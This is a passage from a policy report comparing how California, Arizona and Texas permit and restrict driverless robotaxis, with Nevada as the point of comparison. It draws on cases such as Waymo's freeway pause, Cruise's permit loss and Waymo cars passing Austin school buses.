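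Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets too, although California had no authority there. According to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026), its cars had used freeways in five areas: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Riders in San Diego and Las Vegas lost no freeway service because Waymo had not offered it there. Waymo continued to test on freeways with specialists at the wheel.

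The restriction lasts until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. According to Potter, the California DMV wants proof that the system can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, and the agency has set no timetable.

### Is the system worth the delay?

The industry reasonably complains that two agencies review the same territory one after the other. A company must also return to the California DMV to add a vehicle model or change its hours. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a law firm's review of the April rules, describes further work after approval, including training first responders, replying to police notices and answering the DMV's requests for information.

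These duties are hardest on small companies. A firm with five test cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would need 100 days to complete 50,000 miles and another 100 for the driverless stage. A firm with 50 such cars would need 20 days for both stages. The California DMV's $3,275 fee is a minor part of the cost, and is far below the $60,000 Waymo paid to apply to Nevada's Authority.

The number of companies with permits to test self-driving cars with a driver in California has also fallen, from a peak of 58 to 36 in June 2026. The California State Assembly paper describes Waymo as the only company with a deployment permit for driverless cars, though elsewhere it allows that there may be a second. Regulation may have contributed to the decline, but many self-driving companies have failed or merged for lack of money.

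Pony.ai is a better example for the industry. One of its test cars hit a road divider and a sign in October 2021, and California quickly withdrew its driverless permit. NHTSA later traced the crash to a rare rounding error, found that the company had fixed it immediately, and did not require the three affected cars to leave the road permanently. California let Pony.ai resume in 2022, but only with a safety driver. The company also lost its permit a second time, over its test drivers' safety violations, before moving its operations to China.

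The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company. In August 2023, days after the Commission let Cruise expand, its cars blocked emergency crews and one collided with a fire truck. The California DMV negotiated a 50% cut in Cruise's fleet. That October, a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged her 20 feet. The DMV withdrew Cruise's permits after allegations that the company had paused its video of the crash before the dragging began. General Motors later ended the service.

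In both the Cruise case and the freeway case, California caught the problem after approving the service. The Commission approved Waymo's expansion, including freeways, less than three months after the May incursions. Its reported questions were about children and power cuts. The routine reports might not have revealed the November incidents either, because companies don't have to report a car that drives through a closed lane without crashing or getting stuck. The power to restrict a permit quickly has therefore proved more useful than the long review beforehand, and Nevada could adopt that power without making companies wait 198 days for a permit.

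## How the rules of Arizona and Texas differ

Arizona and Texas both let a company start driverless rides based on its own written statements, with no limit on its fleet and no public vote. Arizona has worked this way since 2018. Texas required no state permission until May 28, 2026, when companies running driverless cars commercially first needed authorization from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles (the Texas DMV). Both states also have an explicit procedure for restricting dangerous robotaxis, which Nevada lacks. In either state, a company can usually avoid a restriction by correcting the problem and certifying that it has done so.

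### Arizona's orders and the 2021 statute

Governor Doug Ducey opened Arizona's roads to self-driving cars through executive orders in 2015 and on March 1, 2018. Under the orders, a company had to state in writing that it met all applicable requirements before running a car with nobody aboard, according to the Alternative Fuels Data Center, a U.S. Energy Department site. The state would suspend or revoke permission if the company violated any applicable law or regulation. The Arizona Department of Public Safety published a protocol for police on May 14, 2018, according to a bill summary from the Arizona House of Representatives.

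In 2021 the Legislature wrote the system into title 28 of the Arizona Revised Statutes but narrowed the grounds for stopping a company. The Goldwater Institute, a free-market think tank, approves of the narrower grounds. It notes that the Arizona Department of Transportation has "only the powers granted explicitly by the statute" to restrict the cars, and argues that the certainty benefits companies. The institute counted 13 companies with permission to test or operate.

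### What Waymo has to file in Phoenix

To run empty cars in Phoenix, Waymo must give the transportation department a written statement. The Arizona Legislature's *28-9702. Operation of autonomous vehicles* lists what the company acknowledges in it:

- The car complies with federal law and safety standards and has the required labels, including a reference to any federal exemption.
- It "will achieve a minimal risk condition" if its system fails and can no longer drive.
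- It is capable of obeying Arizona's traffic and vehicle safety laws, and the company may receive the ticket if it doesn't.
- It meets the state's title, registration, licensing and insurance requirements.

Arizona, like Nevada, relies on self-certification, but its required promise to obey traffic law expressly covers cars with nobody aboard, which avoids the drafting gap in Nevada's chapter 482A. The Arizona statute also does not mention approval. A company may operate once it "submits" its papers, and the department can send a cease-and-desist letter if it hasn't. The same papers cover testing and commercial service, according to the Arizona Department of Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Testing and Operating WITHOUT Driver*, so the point at which a test becomes a service matters much less than in Nevada.

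Waymo must also file a law enforcement interaction plan with the transportation and public safety departments. The plan must follow the 2018 police protocol, which sets out what first responders need to know about handling the cars in emergencies and traffic stops. The Arizona Legislature's *28-9703. Department of public safety; law enforcement protocols; law enforcement interaction plan* lets the public safety department revise the protocol after giving companies that have filed statements a chance to comment, but it does not provide that chance to cities or the public.

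Under the Arizona Department of Public Safety's protocol, an officer tickets an empty car by looking up the owner in the state's vehicle records and sending the ticket by email or post. Nevada leaves this procedure open.

Arizona requires a further permit to sell rides, but it did not create a new one for robotaxis. The Arizona Legislature's *28-9704. On-demand autonomous vehicle networks* places driverless services under the state's ordinary ride-hailing law, except for provisions that make sense only for human drivers. An older copy of that law requires the network to hold a state permit. The Legislature's *28-9701. Definitions* covers networks that use driverless cars "exclusively or in addition to other vehicles". Waymo's app is an example of the first kind and Uber's of the second, since a partnership in Phoenix lets Uber customers hail Waymo cars, according to School Transportation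 News' *NHTSA Investigates Autonomous Waymo Rides After Illegal School Bus Passing*. Uber would presumably use its existing permit in Arizona, whereas in Nevada its subsidiary Aviari had to apply for a new one.

Arizona's statute on driverless operation does not set its own insurance minimum. Waymo states that its cars meet the insurance requirements in title 28 that apply to them. Nevada set a $1.5 million minimum specifically for robotaxi trips.

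### After a serious crash in Phoenix

If an empty Waymo breaks a cyclist's leg in Phoenix, Arizona requires immediate notice to the local police "by the quickest means of communication". The Arizona Legislature's *28-666. Notice of vehicle accident; autonomous vehicles; neighborhood occupantless electric vehicles* lets the car's owner, or someone acting for the owner, give that notice. The police then investigate under the same law as they would any other collision.

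Justia's *28-9708. Enforcement* (2025) gives the transportation department a separate, slower procedure. If the department has evidence that a car is probably "not in safe mechanical condition" and is likely to endanger people on the road, it can ask Waymo for information, and Waymo must respond with documents, a meeting, a demonstration or something similar. If the department concludes that the car is unsafe, it may send notice that it intends to suspend the car's registration or restrict its operation.

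Waymo can prevent the suspension by certifying by the deadline that it has dealt with the problem and explaining how. The department can impose the suspension only if Waymo misses the deadline or the certification "is not true and accurate". Waymo can also request a hearing within 10 days of the notice, and the state must hold it within 60 days of the request.

The department seems to have the better reading, because the section lists "adjustments made to the automated driving system" as an example of a correction, which would be odd if software faults were outside its scope. The company could still argue from the word "mechanical" that a Waymo with sound brakes is in perfect mechanical condition even if its software misjudges cyclists.

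The department would still have trouble acting quickly. The section refers to the registration of "an autonomous vehicle", so a fault shared by the whole fleet might require a notice covering every car. The section also gives the department no power to stop the cars on the day of the crash. Arizona can act immediately over missing paperwork but not over dangerous driving. The 2018 order said permission could be revoked for any violation, but the statute does not include that provision.

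### The Texas laws of 2017 and 2025

Texas Senate Bill 2205, passed in 2017, made a short list of conditions the exclusive law on self-driving cars and barred state agencies and cities from adding to it. The Texas Legislature's 2025 act, *S.B. No. 2807*, shows the wording it deleted, which required a car to comply with federal law, be capable of obeying traffic law, have a recording device, and be registered, titled and insured. Companies did not have to tell the state that their cars met these conditions.

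The 2025 act kept the conditions and added a requirement that a car be able to reach a minimal risk condition, which it defines as "a stable and stopped condition". This is more specific than Nevada's "reasonably safe state", although neither law requires the car to stop out of traffic.

The act took effect on September 1, 2025, but companies did not have to comply until 90 days after the state's new rules took effect. The last of those rules took effect on February 27, 2026, so the state could enforce the authorization requirement from May 28, according to the Texas DMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*. The department had begun accepting applications by April 21.

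An applicant acknowledges in writing that its cars meet all six conditions. It also certifies that it has given the Texas Department of Public Safety a plan for emergency crews. The plan must explain how to reach a support specialist, move or tow the car, and tell whether the automated driving system is on. Once the Texas DMV verifies that the application is complete, it "shall approve" the application. There is no fee, and the authorization does not expire. The company must report material changes to its documents within 30 days.

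The requirement covers only commercial trips without a human driver, so a private owner doesn't need an authorization. A company that runs these trips without one commits a Class B misdemeanor, and each day is a separate offense. Nevada's chapter 706B rules out criminal penalties.

Texas also requires a second permit for companies that connect passengers with driverless cars for compensation. The act now classes them as "transportation network companies", the legal term for ride-hailing businesses, and all such businesses need this permit. The car counts as a ride-hailing driver for insurance purposes. In Austin, where customers can hail Waymo cars through Uber, Uber would hold the ride-hailing permit and Waymo the authorization for the cars. The act also exempts robotaxis from the rule that ride-hailing cars have four doors, an exemption that helps Tesla's two-seat Cybercab.

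Waymo almost certainly has its authorization, because a company can list vehicles on the Texas DMV's new public register only after the department approves its application. A Serbian news item, *Waymo dominira registracijama vozila* (2026), reported in June that Waymo had 577 vehicles on the register and Avride, another developer, had 317. The date of Waymo's approval is unclear.

### When Texas can suspend an authorization

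The Texas DMV may suspend, revoke or cancel an authorization immediately if a company fails to keep its documents current. It must lift the suspension promptly once the company supplies them.

The department must meet a much higher standard to act on dangerous driving. It must determine that a car "is not in safe operational condition" and that operating it endangers the public. Under the act, operation endangers the public if it has caused, or is likely to cause, "serious bodily injury", a criminal-law term for injuries that, for example, risk death or leave lasting impairment. The cyclist's broken leg in the Phoenix example might not qualify if it healed well.

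The department must then send the company a notice with its evidence and give it a reasonable period to fix the problem. If the company does not fix the problem and certify the fix, the department issues a decision to suspend the authorization or restrict the cars. The company has 10 days to ask for a review, and the decision takes effect only when it becomes final.

A company can still ask for a hearing after that. By statute, its authorization is automatically reinstated if the hearing isn't held within 60 days of the final decision. On its website, the Texas DMV counts the 60 days from its request for the hearing, which could be up to 20 days after the decision. The statute should prevail, so a company could get its authorization back sooner than the website implies.

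The department announced in *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026) that the public can file complaints online. But it says it is "unlikely to take administrative enforcement action" in cases that do not meet the serious-injury standard. The police would usually handle a robotaxi that blocks a street for an hour.

### Waymo and Austin's school buses

In fall 2025, Waymo's cars in Austin began driving past school buses that had stopped to load or unload children. These failures to stop are a good test of both Texas laws because they were frequent and dangerous but caused no reported harm.

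Waymo explained the original fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Software it released on August 20 had changed how its cars predicted what other road users would do. After stopping for a school bus, a car could determine that it was in the bus's way and drive on to clear the path. Waymo installed a fix between November 5 and 17, and in December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

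The Austin school district used traffic tickets, the only tool it had. Cameras on the buses record passing cars, a contractor screens the footage, and the district's police mail a ticket to the registered owner, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* reports that on October 29 the district's lawyer asked Waymo to pay $2,100 in outstanding fines. Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the district's police, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that Waymo had paid every ticket on time, which seems to conflict with the lawyer's request.

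On November 20 the district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. The district had recorded 19 violations, about 1.5 a week, according to Community Impact (2025). Four days later Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked the company in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether it had stopped operating during those hours or planned to. Pickford said Waymo refused the district's request.

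Under the 2017 law, nobody in Texas could overrule that refusal. The city could not regulate the cars, and no state agency had issued a permit it could suspend. By March 2026 the district had issued 25 tickets at $300 each, totaling $7,500, a trivial sum for Waymo. Pickford said human drivers tend not to reoffend once ticketed, but "the Waymos were not learning".

Human drivers passed buses far more often than Waymo's cars did. The district had issued more than 7,000 tickets in all by the time Waymo's count reached 24. But human drivers also vastly outnumber Waymo's cars, so the totals don't show which drives better around buses. Unlike a human driver's mistake, a software fault is present in every car running that version, and one company can correct it everywhere.

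The 2025 law would have given Texas a way to intervene. The Texas DMV could have argued that driving past children as they board is likely to cause serious injury eventually. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Reuters, in Claims Journal, 2026) describes a car that stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo would have replied that nobody had been hurt and that its sensors for avoiding pedestrians were still working. The department had a reasonable case, but after 19 incidents without an injury, it would have been hard to prove that serious injury was "likely".

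If it had succeeded, it could have restricted the cars during school hours, much as the district wanted. But it would first have had to give Waymo time to correct the fault. Waymo finished installing its software fix on November 17, so it could have certified the correction and kept driving.

The violations continued anyway. On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo stopped for a bus on East Oltorf Street and prompted a remote worker in Michigan to say whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. This account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal National Transportation Safety Board. Five other vehicles passed the same bus. Another Waymo passed an Austin bus on March 25, according to the radio station Talk1370.

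The January case shows a weakness in the Texas procedure, which is that the outcome could depend heavily on how the department worded its first notice. If the notice had described the fault as cars failing to stay stopped for school buses, the department could have found that Waymo had not corrected it. If the notice had described the August software error, Waymo could have argued that a worker's mistake was a new problem, which required a new notice and another period for correction.

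NHTSA opened a query on November 6, 2026, into whether the recall had worked. It covers 2,895 vehicles. The agency said that most of the incidents it had identified came after the fix, but it keeps the total confidential. Austin's figures suggest the opposite, since 19 of the district's 25 tickets or recorded violations date from before November 21. NHTSA must be counting incidents in other cities, or ones that never led to a ticket. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out that NHTSA has not found that the fix failed by opening a query. Waymo says that it has received no citations since March. If so, Texas has had no new school-bus tickets on which to test the enforcement powers that took effect in late May.

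### Where Nevada is stricter and where it is looser

Nevada sets more requirements for robotaxi companies before they start operating, while Arizona and Texas have clearer powers over them afterward. The entries for those two states describe their autonomous-vehicle laws.

| | Nevada | Arizona | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet limit | Yes, based on the application fee | None | None |
| Public role before approval | Written protests and a vote at a public meeting | None | None |
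| Crash reports to the regulator | Test crashes, and two summaries of passenger-trip crashes | None; injury crashes go to the police | None; ordinary crash duties apply |
| Local power | Business licenses and airport terms | Airport fees and pickup areas | None |
| Restricting cars that drive dangerously | Legally doubtful | After notice and a chance to correct | After notice and a chance to correct |

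Tesla's growth in Texas shows the difference a fleet limit makes. On November 26, 2026, the company added 285 Cybercabs to the state register, bringing its total to 1,107, according to *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (Hale, 2026). That is more cars than Waymo may run in Nevada during its first 12 months. Riders had spotted only 518 of them, so the register better indicates how many cars a company may use than how many are on the road. Still, anyone can look up a company's cars in the Texas register, while Nevada keeps its DMV filings confidential.

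The Arizona and Texas procedures provide hearings only for companies that dispute a restriction. Taxi firms and residents have no formal chance to object beforehand. Nevada's protest period formally offers objectors more, though it did little to help the taxi companies.

Nevada's crash-reporting rules go slightly further than those of Arizona and Texas. In September 2025 the Arizona Department of Transportation (2025) listed reporting requirements only as a "possible codification". A bill introduced in 2026, the Arizona Legislature's *autonomous vehicles; safety; data*, would have changed the police-protocol section of state law, among others. The version of that section on the Legislature's website lacks the bill's new wording, so the bill probably did not become law.

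Arizona's cities have even less power than Clark County. They may not impose "any tax, fee, for-hire vehicle requirement or other requirement" on the cars, according to Counsel Stack's *Autonomous vehicles; fees prohibited; exceptions; enforcement* (2026), and the exceptions do not include an ordinary business license. Arizona airports may designate pickup areas and charge reasonable fees in line with what similar services pay, according to FindLaw's *§ 28-9706. Autonomous vehicles; fees prohibited; exceptions; enforcement*. Harry Reid airport has considerably broader power because it can impose "any other requirement". The Texas ban on local regulation has no airport exception, although other Texas laws may give airports some control.

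Austin can still keep records of problems with self-driving cars. It had logged 230 by March 2026, including collisions, near misses and blocked traffic, The Texas Tribune reported. On March 1 a Waymo blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting downtown. A police officer got into the car and drove it into a parking garage within two minutes of arriving, and officials said the delay had not significantly affected the response.

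Texas and Arizona now require companies to have a plan for how first responders should handle driverless cars before they can offer driverless service. Austin had trained its first responders to handle these cars before any state rule required such a plan. Nevada's nearest equivalent is the 24-hour emergency contact, which doesn't include instructions for moving the car.
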